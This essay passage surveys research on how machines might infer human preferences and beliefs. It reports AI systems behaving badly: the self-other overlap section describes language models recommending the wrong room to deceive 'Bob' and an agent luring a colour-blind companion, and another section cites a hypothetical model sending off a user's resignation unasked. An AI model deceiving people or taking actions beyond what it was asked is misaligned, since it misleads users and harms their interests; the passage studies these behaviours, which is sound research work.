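Suppose he starts with no idea what share of people enjoy the tickets, so he considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior and write it as Beta(1, 1). In a Beta(a, b) prior, the two numbers work roughly like a count of people he has already met, a who like the tickets and b who don't. If he finds that he likes them too, he should add himself to the count:

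P(the next person likes them) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

With the uniform prior, this comes to 2/3. If he dislikes the tickets, the numerator stays at a, and the answer is 1/3. Someone who knows more at the start should change their estimate less. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, a person who likes the tickets should put the chance at 11/21, or 52 percent, and one who dislikes them at 10/21, or 48 percent.

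Two people who both reason perfectly can therefore disagree about a stranger, because each is inclined to think the stranger is like himself. Learning that the woman bought 52 lottery tickets would not reduce their disagreement if weakness explains the purchases as well as pleasure does.

The calculation also helps us judge when people project too much. The gap between the estimates of people who like something and people who don't should be 1/(a + b + 1). In Ross and colleagues' study, students who preferred brown bread thought that preference was 16 points more common than other students did. That gap would be right for someone who knew the preferences of only about five other people. Students have seen far more people than that eat bread, so they probably gave their own taste too much weight. The 29-point gap over the sandwich board is harder to fault, because few of the students can have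 seen anyone face that choice. People can also project too little. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that people would often have predicted others' opinions more accurately if they had projected more.

One's own preference has no special standing in this calculation. A stranger's preference counts for exactly as much, and once the man has heard from a hundred other people, his own moves his estimate by only about one percentage point. It counts at all only because he comes from the population he is judging. A machine does not. If it would have come to like lottery tickets whether they delighted everyone or no one, then its liking them leaves the estimate at one half. (A language model is a partial exception, since human writing shaped whatever preferences it has. But it could draw on the writing directly.)

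A machine has little use for projection as a kind of sampling, since a survey would work better. But people also project by applying their own decision-making to someone else's situation, and a survey can't replace this when the situation is new. A designer who wants a machine to do the same has to choose whose decision-making it applies. The obvious candidate is the machine's own, which works best in games where the other player is a similar machine.

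### One network for two players

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work out another player's goal by asking what they themselves would have been after if they had made the same moves. Each agent has a neural network f that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other player's goal. The network outputs a probability for each possible action and an estimate of how well the game will go. The agent uses it in two ways:

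- To act: f(s_self, z_self, z_other; θ)
- To interpret the other player: f(s_other, z_other, z_self; θ)

Here s is the game state as seen from one player's position, z is a goal, and θ is the network's learned parameters. Both lines use the same θ, with only the positions and goals swapped. The agent does inverse planning with its own policy as the planner. After each move by the other player, it adjusts its guess z_other in several small steps so that its own network, put in that player's place, becomes more likely to make the move it just saw.

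In the first of three games, two agents collect coins of three colours on a small grid. Each agent has a colour as its goal and can't see the other's. Both lose points for coins of the third colour. The self-modelling agents scored higher than three kinds of agent that did not infer goals. Two of those kinds had learned to predict their partner's next move about half the time, but they still picked up as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's colour. They could predict some of their partner's behaviour without having worked out its goal.

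In the second game, two agents need overlapping ingredients for their recipes, but there are only enough for one of them to finish. The self-modelling agent won 75 to 80 percent of its games against the other kinds of agent, though it lost by a wide margin to one that knew its opponent's recipe from the start. In the third game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. The self-modelling agent's advantage was smaller in this game. An agent can use its own network to interpret its partner here only if it has learned both roles, which takes longer.

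Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of episodes. They did this without a hand-written planner, an advantage over inverse planning. If two agents share a bad habit, each one's network already contains it, so neither has to mistake the other's habit for a goal. A man who himself gives in at the lottery counter might recognise the woman's weakness for the same reason.

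But the agents' goals all came from a short list, and each agent had practised pursuing every goal on it. An agent can't recognise in someone else a goal it has never had itself. Raileanu and colleagues leave to future work players with different reward functions, abilities or strategies, and more generally any player unlike oneself. A machine trying to understand a person faces that case from the start, and it lacks the person's biases. If it used its own policy as the planner, it would allow for mistakes that it makes but people don't, and it would misread people's own mistakes as goals.

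### Judging another's position by one's own values

An agent can also project its values without looking at what the other does. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, start from a standard method in which a network learns Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. Their agent also imagines trading places with another creature and uses its own Q to estimate how good it would be to be there. It then learns to choose actions by a weighted average of the two:

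target = w × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − w) × γ max Q(s′_swapped, a′)

In this formula, r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, γ discounts later rewards, and w is how selfish the agent is. The agent ignores the other creature when w is 1 and cares only about what it believes the other's reward to be when w is 0.

Bussmann and colleagues tried this on a robot that shares a small grid with a cat. Either can harm the other in a collision, and a harmed cat leaves the grid. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation, and the cat is the only danger, so harming the cat is useful. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. The less selfish ones learned more slowly, but eventually found ways to survive that left the cat unharmed. They had learned that being hit was bad for themselves and valued the cat's position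 accordingly, without being told that harming cats was bad.

In the other experiment, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 point, their second 0.9, and so on down. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points, while a split of five and four yields 7.4 points in total. The split was most equal when the robot gave itself and the human equal weight.

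The robot never tries to work out what the cat or the human wants. It couldn't have learned this by watching them, since both move at random. Its estimates are right only because the experimenters made being hit bad for the cat too, and gave the human the same schedule of points for batteries. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would do a cat no good. They suggest that most creatures share some rewards, such as those for avoiding physical damage, but not others, such as those for eating a particular food. A machine would have to learn which rewards are shared, perhaps from signals that its empathy had failed. They see their method as a way to form a first guess about an unfamiliar kind of agent, which other methods could then correct. Projection seems to have much the same role in people.

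Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, found a way to keep the agent's own values and still allow for different tastes. Their example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. If he sees another person happily eating liquorice, he can understand her by imagining that it is chocolate. Their agent does this with a second network, which redraws the scene the other player sees. The agent then applies its own Q to the redrawn scene. The training of the second network minimises

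(1 − δ) × (mismatch between the action the agent would take in the redrawn scene and the action the other player took) + δ × (difference between the real scene and the redrawn one)

where δ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a scene with as few changes as possible in which the agent would have done what the other player did.

In grid games where each player's goal was to get pellets of its own colour, the network usually redrew the other player's pellets in the agent's colour and turned the agent's pellets into bare floor. Someone inspecting the redrawn scene can therefore see which goals the agent has inferred for the other player. In one game, though, the agent sometimes mistook an object on the way to a goal for a goal. The network turned a button into one of the agent's own pellets. The button lay in front of a door with a pellet behind it, and the other player, who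 couldn't use the button, was heading for the door.

The method also requires the agent to value something as the other player values the liquorice. It assumes that the other player chooses sensibly, so a woman who gives in every Friday would look like a woman with chocolate in front of her. It also gives the other player's wants the same strength as the agent's own. Senadeera and colleagues count this as a benefit because it puts both players' rewards on one scale and narrows down the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. But it does so by making a normative assumption, that people feel about as strongly as the agent does.

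### Whether caring comes with understanding

The agents that competed for ingredients used the goals they inferred to beat their opponents, while agents of the same design used them to help their partners collect coins. Inferring another agent's goal did not determine whether an agent favored that goal. In Bussmann and colleagues' formula, the two are separate terms, and a programmer sets the weight w by hand.

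In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) agrees that understanding does not require caring. But he thinks that brains, and AI systems built somewhat like them, would tend to develop a basic form of caring without anyone planning it.

Millidge argues that a brain builds a detailed model of the world from its senses but gets only a few simple signals of what is good or bad. It can't experience every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model, which predicts how good a situation will be from how the brain represents it. An efficient world model will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because keeping separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the space and twice the data. The reward model will then treat the two situations somewhat alike, and predict that her pain is bad too. Millidge describes this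 as a kind of mistaken generalisation. He infers that people should feel more empathy for those who resemble them, which is what studies find.

Byrnes (2024) replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the brain would soon correct the mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking one does not make an adult like the other. "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" also have different consequences, since only the first leaves me fed. Each time the reward model predicts a reward from Ahmed's meal, none arrives, and the model learns from the error to tell the two situations apart.

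A toy reward model with two weights shows the force of both arguments:

predicted reward = u × (someone eats chocolate) + v × (the eater is me)

Suppose both weights, u and v, start at zero, and the learner's only experience so far is of eating chocolate and getting a reward of 1. If learning adjusts the weights equally, both end at 0.5. The model then predicts a reward of 0.5 when someone else eats chocolate, which is Millidge's effect. But after the learner has watched others eat enough times and got no reward, u falls to 0 and v rises to 1, and the effect disappears.

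Millidge had already answered a version of this objection in the comments on his own post. He thinks such correction often happens, because people become less sensitive to others' suffering when they see a lot of it. He suggested that where empathy persists, another part of the brain may turn the signal into a reward or a penalty, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This concedes much of Byrnes's point, since Byrnes does not object to a special mechanism that sustains empathy but thinks somebody needs to say what it is. Millidge also cites rats that will not press a lever for food if it shocks another rat, but a special mechanism would explain that equally well.

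Byrnes's objection depends on the reward model continuing to learn from cases that involve other people. An AI whose training ended before it met such cases could keep the mistake, but that is a fragile basis for making it care about anyone. Another commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that the AI might adopt another person's desires instead of caring about that person. An agent that models someone who likes chocolate could come to want chocolate for itself, and if chocolate is scarce, the two will compete for it.

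In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he revised as recently as May 2026, Byrnes sketches what the special mechanism could be. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that carries innate reactions. The concepts in the learning part have no labels, so the innate part can't simply look up whether a friend is in pain. This is close to Armstrong's problem of a wiring diagram in which nothing marks the beliefs and the preferences. Byrnes proposes that evolution solved it in four steps:

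1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of people, and raise a flag that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. Learned predictors extend the flag to cases in which nobody is in sight, much as someone can feel jumpy on merely hearing that there is a spider behind him.
3. The innate part steers attention and switches learning on and off, so that each predictor learns only from the relevant moments.
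4. When the flag goes up, attention to one's own bodily feelings drops for a fraction of a second. The innate part takes any feeling that the learning part produces in that moment as a reading of how the other person feels.

The last two steps are meant to keep the brain from treating the reading as an error and unlearning it. A further circuit then makes people care about the reading, so that they enjoy the happiness of those they like and the misery of those they hate. Byrnes is confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the others, but regards the specific circuits for compassion and spite as speculative. If he is roughly right, people project themselves into others by default, but whether they feel compassion or spite depends on separate innate machinery, which an AI would have only if someone built it.

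### Training a model's self and other to overlap

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to train something like empathy directly. They were inspired by findings that people's brains represent their own pain and other people's pain in partly the same way. Their method gives a language model two prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal the item and the model has to recommend a room to him. Further training reduces the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts at one layer.

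In the test, one room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one. Only the model knows which room is which, and it is told that it wants the expensive object for itself. Bob then asks where the expensive object is. Carauleanu and colleagues count the answer as deceptive if the model points him to the cheap one. They also tested the trained models on a treasure hunt and an escape room scenario, where all three models had almost always deceived Bob before the training. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

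| Share of deceptive answers | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, before training, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

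The two larger models' scores on a standard test of general ability fell by about 0.4 points out of 10. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When Bob had seen an object in one place and the model had seen it in another, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob would think it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 percent of the time.

These effects are large, but it is less clear what the models learned. A model recommending a room to itself will name the one with the expensive object, and the training pushes it to treat Bob's case the same way. It may simply have learned to say where the valuable object is. A scenario in which Bob wants the cheap object would help distinguish this from taking Bob's side. Also, for Gemma, the researchers found no drop in the difference between self and other on the measure they used for the other two models. They found one only after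 switching to a different set of layers.

They also applied the method outside language, to a simulated agent that could lure a colour-blind companion to a false target. After training for overlap, the agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. Overlap alone, averaged over at least 500 episodes, distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones every time. Both kinds of agent came from the same simple game, so this is only weak evidence that overlap would expose deceptive systems in general.

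None of this infers anyone's goals. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that later versions could increase the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents the user's. But the quantity they minimise is symmetric, so a model can make the two representations alike either by taking on the user's preferences or by representing the user as sharing its own. The second would be the egocentric error that people make. The designers would need to add a term to the training loss to specify which representation should change.

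### Letting the person do the projecting

A machine could avoid projecting its own values by using the projections that people already make. In his *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong suggests defining theory of mind through the values people mentally assign to hypothetical actions and events that happen to themselves or others. Elsewhere he calls such a judgement a partial preference. It is partial because the person compares a few imagined situations that differ in one or two respects and leaves the rest of the world in the background. The woman with the lottery ticket might picture a Friday evening with a ticket in her bag and one without, and prefer the first. She can do this without taking a view on whether a country with more lotteries would be better.

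Inverse planning infers what a person wanted from their actions, so it needs a model of how they plan. A partial preference comes before the action, so the machine could in principle read it without knowing how well the woman carries out her plans. The machine also doesn't have to resemble her, because she does the imagining. It still needs the normative assumption that the values people assign in imagination are their preferences, or at least what their preferences are formed from.

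The machine needs data on what a person imagined, what she compared it with and which she liked better, and these data are hard to get. She could report them herself, but people have reasons to lie about such things, as Armstrong's poker example shows, and many of these comparisons probably pass too quickly for anyone to report. A brain scan might detect them, but it wouldn't come with labels for what she was comparing or which she preferred.

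Imagined values can also be wrong by the person's own standards. A woman who misjudges how happy winning would make her still has a clear partial preference for the ticket. The answer may also depend on when the person is asked, as it did with the gym-goers and the lost hikers. A woman who gives in every week may dislike the idea of Friday's ticket on Monday but like it at the counter, which gives her two conflicting partial preferences.

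Armstrong expects such conflicts. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing they did not want the ticket, and he describes both kinds as often contradictory, changeable and open to manipulation. Many of these preferences would be undefined in the strange worlds a powerful AI could create. He thinks any rule for combining them will be contentious, but wants someone to write one down so that others can criticise it.

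The definition also covers events that happen to others, so somebody has to choose whose imagination to use. Her friends assign values to her ticket too, and they disagree. A commenter on the agenda proposed treating preferences as relative to a theory of mind. A person may then have different preferences under different theories, and the preferences that appear under more than one are more trustworthy. This might work quite well among her friends, who could all agree that she wants to save money and differ only about the ticket. But if one of the theories holds that people hate everything they do, almost no preference will appear under all of them, so somebody also has to decide which theories of mind to include.

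## The case that labelled examples and human text are enough

Children learn the word "want" by hearing people say it about a hungry baby, a dog scratching at a door or a brother who won't hand over a toy. They soon use it much as everyone else does, though nobody first decided which theory of mind they should have. On the last of the four views, a machine could learn the concept in the same way. People would label some clear cases of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the machine would infer the rest from what it has already learned about human behaviour and writing.

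### Doorknobs and flooping machines

In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argued that people can read one another's motives only because they share an empathy module. He took the module's errors, such as seeing motives in the weather or the stock market, as a sign that it exists. Someone with a weaker module would make fewer of these errors but misread people more often.

A commenter, identified as steve2152 in Armstrong's September 2020 follow-up post *Dehumanisation errors*, disagreed. He thought people acquire the everyday concept of a motive as they do the concept of a doorknob, through a general ability to sort what they observe into categories, without a special module. Someone who hears others say "doorknob" in ten situations looks for the category that all ten share and attaches the word to it. For motives, one of the ten examples might be that a person in a normal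 state of mind who says she wants to do something is probably motivated to do it. Both concepts have unclear edges, where the natural reply to "is that a doorknob?" or "what is Alice's motivation here?" is to ask what exactly the other person means.

He thought this would work even for aliens. If they had the ten examples, plus videos and plenty of other unlabelled information about humans, their concept of motivation would at least overlap with ours in situations far from the edge cases. Their own motives and biases could be nothing like ours, as long as they modelled the world in a broadly similar way, which he found plausible because they live in the same universe.

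Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, however loose the category, whereas goals are interpretations that an observer puts on an agent.

The next comment, apparently from steve2152 again, describes a new factory worker's first day, spent shadowing Alice, who watches the machines on the line. Alice goes to the Big Machine, says that it's "flooping again", whacks it, and says she thinks that fixed it. This happens a few times a day. Over time, the worker learns that the usual signs of flooping are a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place. None of these signs is always there, and sometimes neither Alice nor the worker could say whether the machine is really flooping. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted". After learning enough of these, they would have the general concept of wanting.

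Flooping is still a condition of a machine, so Armstrong could give the same answer. Rudeness might be a closer comparison. Whether a remark is rude depends on the people judging it, and a complete physical description of the remark would not be enough to determine whether it is rude. Children still learn what is rude from examples. Armstrong's answer is therefore a good reason to think the labels have to come from people, but it doesn't show that labels are not enough.

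The commenter accepted the theorem. He took it to be about fitting people to a mathematical model in which a planner pursues a reward function, and he thought people don't fit that model. He proposed instead to build a predictive model of people without any labels, then form a fuzzy category around the cases that people have marked as motivation. He argued that the way the learner tends to generalise matters less as the number of labels grows, and that with astronomically many labels it could just look up the answer. Armstrong corrected one detail, pointing out that the theorem covers any sort of agent pursuing a reward function, not only a roughly rational one. The commenter amended his description but kept his argument.

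He is right about the lookup table, but ten examples are far fewer than an astronomical number. With only ten, what the learner infers depends almost entirely on which categories it already tends to use. Suppose that in all ten a person says she wants to do something and then does it. A learner could conclude that people want whatever they do, which is the greedy account of the man with the umbrella. One more example would rule this out if it showed someone buying a lottery ticket and people had labelled the purchase a mistake. So the choice of examples matters as much as their number, and they need to include mistakes.

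In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong himself describes a target for such a learner. He writes that people's theories of mind are similar enough that there is a rough "universal human theory of mind", a shared way of inferring preferences from behaviour. When he says that somebody has misread another person's goals, he means that their reading departs from this shared theory. If he is right, labels from different people should mostly agree, and a machine that learned to reproduce them would be correct by the only standard he recognises. Some uncertainty would remain, because people's theories of mind do not agree perfectly. For example, the friends of the woman with the lottery ticket would label her purchase in at least three different ways.

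### From a few labels to the whole library

Armstrong had already described how a small number of labels might be enough. His optimistic scenario, from August 2020, works like this:

1. People label a small set of cases, D. They might mark a particular example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, as a bias. They can also include general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational, or that they often don't think of courses of action they have never seen.
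2. The algorithm generalises from D to form its own categories of preferences, beliefs and biases. Armstrong marks their names with an asterisk, since they may not match the human categories.
3. The algorithm uses these rough categories to interpret a far larger body of material, D′, which includes psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. It can now treat what people write about preferences as evidence about preferences, and begin to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.
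4. Having learned from D′ what people mean by a preference, it separates a particular person's preferences from her beliefs and biases.

Armstrong points out an apparent contradiction. D contains little information, yet separating preferences from biases may take a great deal. He resolves this by treating D as a key, which only has to give the algorithm access to the information in D′. In the same way, a few examples and a pointer to the Wikipedia page on theory of mind might be enough for the algorithm to extract a reasonable copy of the interpreter.

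D′ has one advantage over any single friend of the woman with the ticket because many people wrote it. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) cites a growing body of research in which language models' answers approximate the spread of human opinion in surveys surprisingly well. Some researchers describe the models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". If one friend projects his dislike of gambling onto her and another projects his enjoyment, a learner that draws on both will learn that people differ, but it would still inherit any error that nearly everyone makes.

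An invented example shows what D′ could add. An observer could not tell from the 52 Friday ticket purchases whether the woman enjoys the game or gives in to it, so suppose he thinks the two equally likely. She then writes on an internet forum that she hates buying the tickets. Say that 20 percent of women who give in every week would write this at some point, compared with 1 percent of those who enjoy the game. Her post should raise his confidence that she gives in from 50 percent, where a year of purchases had left it, to 95 percent.

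Armstrong warns that the algorithm might not treat the sentence as testimony. It could explain everything the woman does, including her writing, by assuming that she always acts rationally. Perhaps she wanted the ticket and also wanted sympathy. This account predicts the forum post as well as the other one does, so the post isn't evidence for either over the other. His own example is a dishonest politician's speech, which no sensible listener would take literally. More text wouldn't solve the problem, because a psychology paper can also be read as mere behaviour that could have been expected of its author. Even the complete policies of every human being wouldn't solve it.

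Armstrong also gives an example from a sincere writer, Herodotus, who wrote that civil strife is worse than a united war effort by as much as war is worse than peace. Before using this as evidence of what people prefer, a careful reader would want to know whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and how warfare and people's preferences have changed since. Answering these questions requires understanding what preferences, beliefs and biases are. An algorithm may therefore need that understanding before it can learn it from human text.

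A cleverer algorithm wouldn't escape this circle. Armstrong compares it to AIXI, an idealised superintelligence that no computer could run, which would still missort pictures if people mislabelled the examples or gave it too few to settle the ambiguous cases. If the algorithm can't escape, the result is his pessimistic scenario, in which preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate.

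His opponents can reasonably reply that human writing is already partly labelled. Whenever somebody writes "I gave in again" or "he only did it because he thought the shop was closed", they have marked a bias or a false belief. D′ may contain millions of such labels. Learning when people mean them also helps an algorithm predict text, since a woman who sincerely regrets her tickets will write different things next week from one who only wants sympathy. The theorem still holds, because some contrived account would predict all of her writing equally well. But a learner that has picked up how people use the words "regret" and "temptation" doesn't have to invent those categories.

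Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of as another way to need fewer labels. The same beliefs and preferences should be behind both, so a difference between action and approval probably comes from bias. For example, people tend to discount the future more when they act than when they say what they prefer. The woman who gives in would buy the ticket on Friday but disapprove of the purchase if asked, while the woman who enjoys the game would approve. The woman who misjudges the odds would also approve, so this method would miss her mistake. Approval can also be biased, such as by a wish to look sensible in front of friends. Martin expected that people would still have to supply labels and say what counts as a bias, but perhaps much less often.

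### Training on behaviour with known rewards

The label can be the reward function itself. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour already labelled with the correct reward function. The network learns which rewards go with which behaviour, and they assume no planner.

The training data cover many tasks. Each task comes with a set of recorded behaviours, τ₁ to τ_N, and a separate set of states with the reward r(s) for each. One part of the network, f, condenses the behaviours into a summary of what the agent seems to be after. The other part, g, takes this summary and a state s, and predicts the reward there. Training reduces the average of

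(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s))²

across all the tasks and states. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recorded behaviour. In fact it is better if they cover everywhere that a robot might later go while trying to earn the inferred reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data this method does as well as the behaviour allows. The inferred reward converges to the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by each one's probability given the behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the network's best settings, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

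This guarantee is about an average, which matters for the lottery. After the two-dollar price, a ticket leaves the woman who enjoys the game 40 cents better off and the woman who gives in 50 cents worse off. Their purchases look the same, so the network can only estimate the average over the people in its training data. If half of them give in, the average is a loss of 5 cents, and if 40 percent do, it is a gain of 4 cents. A machine acting on these estimates would discourage both women in the first case and encourage both in the second.

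When the behaviour does identify the goal, the results are impressive. In most of the experiments, a simulated robot arm has to reach a point or pick up an object and move it. Schwarzer and colleagues usually trained the network on 1,280 tasks with 100 recorded behaviours each. They scored success as the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the arm closed, so a score of 1 means it reached the goal.

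In one experiment, the recorded arm only gestured towards the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards, while three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. In another experiment, the recorded arm moved confidently to the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. Anyone assuming noisy rationality would conclude that the wrong place was the goal. The network still inferred nearly the right rewards, as long as the goal could be worked out from the error. The labels therefore ruled out a planner close to the anti-greedy one, which observation alone can't rule out.

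The same approach came close to the highest possible score for every kind of biased agent in the grid worlds where Shah and his colleagues had tried to learn people's biases. It always did at least as well as their method of learning a planner from known rewards.

The method does need a lot of labels. When the recorded arm circled around a wrong position, the score for reaching fell from 0.93 with the full data to 0.50 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each. The score for picking up and placing an object fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Where the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without achieving the goal.

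All the labels came from the simulator, where somebody had written the reward function in advance. Schwarzer and colleagues call it an open problem to extend the method to rewards that have to be estimated, for example from people's preferences or facial expressions. Other researchers have given real people tasks with known goals, such as driving without hitting anything, and recorded their behaviour. But people pursuing a goal that an experimenter chose have little reason to give in to temptation. The guarantee applies only to new behaviour of the same kind as the labelled examples, so with labels from the driving task it would not cover behaviour at the lottery counter.

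Labels for beliefs are just as hard to find. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) train a network on the routes of simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network infers what each pedestrian likes from ten earlier walks, then compares those walks with five recent ones to infer what she believes. If she has stopped visiting her favourite café, she may think it has closed. The network then has to predict her likely destination from these inferred likes and beliefs and her route so far.

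For new pedestrians with unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs, the network predicted the right destination 38 percent of the time at the halfway point. A similar network that had the same labels, but could predict the destination without using the inferred likes and beliefs, was right 29 percent of the time. Inverse planning with a model of how the pedestrians move reached 40 percent. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's inferred likes with a taste for food, the predicted destination shifted towards places to eat.

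The network was much worse at inferring beliefs. It scored only 33 percent, on a measure that combines precision and completeness, at spotting places that pedestrians falsely thought were closed. Removing beliefs from the network changed its predictions of destinations by less than one percentage point. Doering and colleagues chose a simulation because real records of where people go contain no labels for what they believed or wanted. Without such labels, they write, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has only learned something correlated with them.

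### What language models can do

Large language models come closer to Armstrong's optimistic scenario than any of these networks. Their training text covers much of D′, and the human feedback they receive afterwards could serve as D. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, suggests that a model would be more useful if it could tell what a user wants. Someone who asks for help filing a tax return, for example, may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work. A model that guesses wrong could do real damage if it can also act. In Street's example, a user complains about his boss and the model sends off his resignation.

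The most recent tests use games. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models from 2025 play an employee who chooses each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the employee's expectations. The models either chose directly or first predicted the employer's move, in which case the prediction determined their choice. Sixty-seven people played the same game.

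| Model, tested August to October 2025 | Average payoff when simply choosing | Average payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |

GPT-5 did about as well as the human players, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, and everything else did worse. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to how sophisticated its opponent was and outperformed the 184 people who played.

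The last column of the table is a reason for caution. Predicting first raised Gemini's payoff by more than half, although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Its play must have improved for some reason other than a better reading of the other player. Across the models and the human group, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so Gemini may have become harder to predict. Sohail and colleagues also test which model of reasoning best fits each player's choices, which is better evidence than the payoffs alone. But the players already knew what the opponent stood to gain from each move, so they only had to predict its actions and didn't have to infer its goals.

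*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, performed at human level on false-belief tasks like the story about Sally's ball, and above it on tests of irony and other non-literal language. The classic tasks could have been in the model's training data, so for Michal Kosinski's 2024 study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones. In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tasks could make the models of the time fail. The changes removed the character's false belief, for example by making a container transparent so that the character could see what was inside. Later researchers traced many such errors to the models' poor grasp of the physical situation rather than to a failure to represent beliefs.

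The debate over whether language models have theory of mind has continued as models have improved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models play characters and state their thoughts before each line they speak. Even strong models did worse than people, especially at understanding false beliefs. The survey treats the debate as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the Sally task on children because a child who passes it tends to show other signs of understanding minds, but a model could pass it without showing any of them.

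The content of these tests limits their use for goal inference more than the possibility of shortcuts does. The plot of a false-belief story determines the right answer, but nothing comparable determines whether the woman with the lottery ticket is making a mistake, which is the kind of question we would want an interpreter to answer. An interpreter could get a perfect score on false beliefs and still have no idea how people would judge her.

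### Whether models judge people as people do

A more relevant comparison comes from *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models in 2024, including GPT-4o, on two tasks, one the reverse of the other.

In the first task, the models predicted what people would choose in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as five dollars for certain or an even chance of ten. Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. When it answered straight away, both correlations were lower, at 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with people's choices.

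The second task was Jern and colleagues' ranking experiment with candy and electric shocks. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. People depart further from the rational formula when ranking shocks, and there the model's rankings were closer to the human ones than to the formula's. Liu and colleagues shuffled and reworded the materials so that the model could not rely on having seen the original study.

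So the models judged choices much as people do, but misjudged what people choose. Liu and colleagues suggest that people make a similar error by expecting others to be more rational than they really are. One earlier study found that people expect others to be less drawn to risk, or less averse to it, than they are themselves. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so it's unclear whether the models' error is larger than people's.

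Matching human judgements, errors included, is the right result if the machine is meant to copy the interpreter. But the errors matter if it is meant to help the woman with the lottery ticket, because a model that assumes people always take the better gamble would tend to infer from her purchases that she enjoys the game.

Liu and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is also relevant to D′. Editing removes faulty reasoning from books, news articles and blog posts, so the text that models learn from may make people look more sensible than they are. If so, human writing has too few of the examples a learner needs to recognise a mistake.

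All five models are now more than two years old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while large advanced models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But these findings describe the models' own choices, and a model that chooses as people do could still predict that people will choose rationally.

GPT-4o's results in the gambling task could come from projection. When it made the choices itself, reasoning step by step, they had a correlation of 0.90 with the rational rule, close to the 0.94 for its predictions of other people. A model would produce this pattern if it predicted that everyone would choose as it does, but also if it used a theory that people are rational.

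Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, the same kind of change Premack and Woodruff made when they put a different actor in Sarah's films. The predictions became less rational and closer to human choices. Because they changed, the model was not just giving its own choice.

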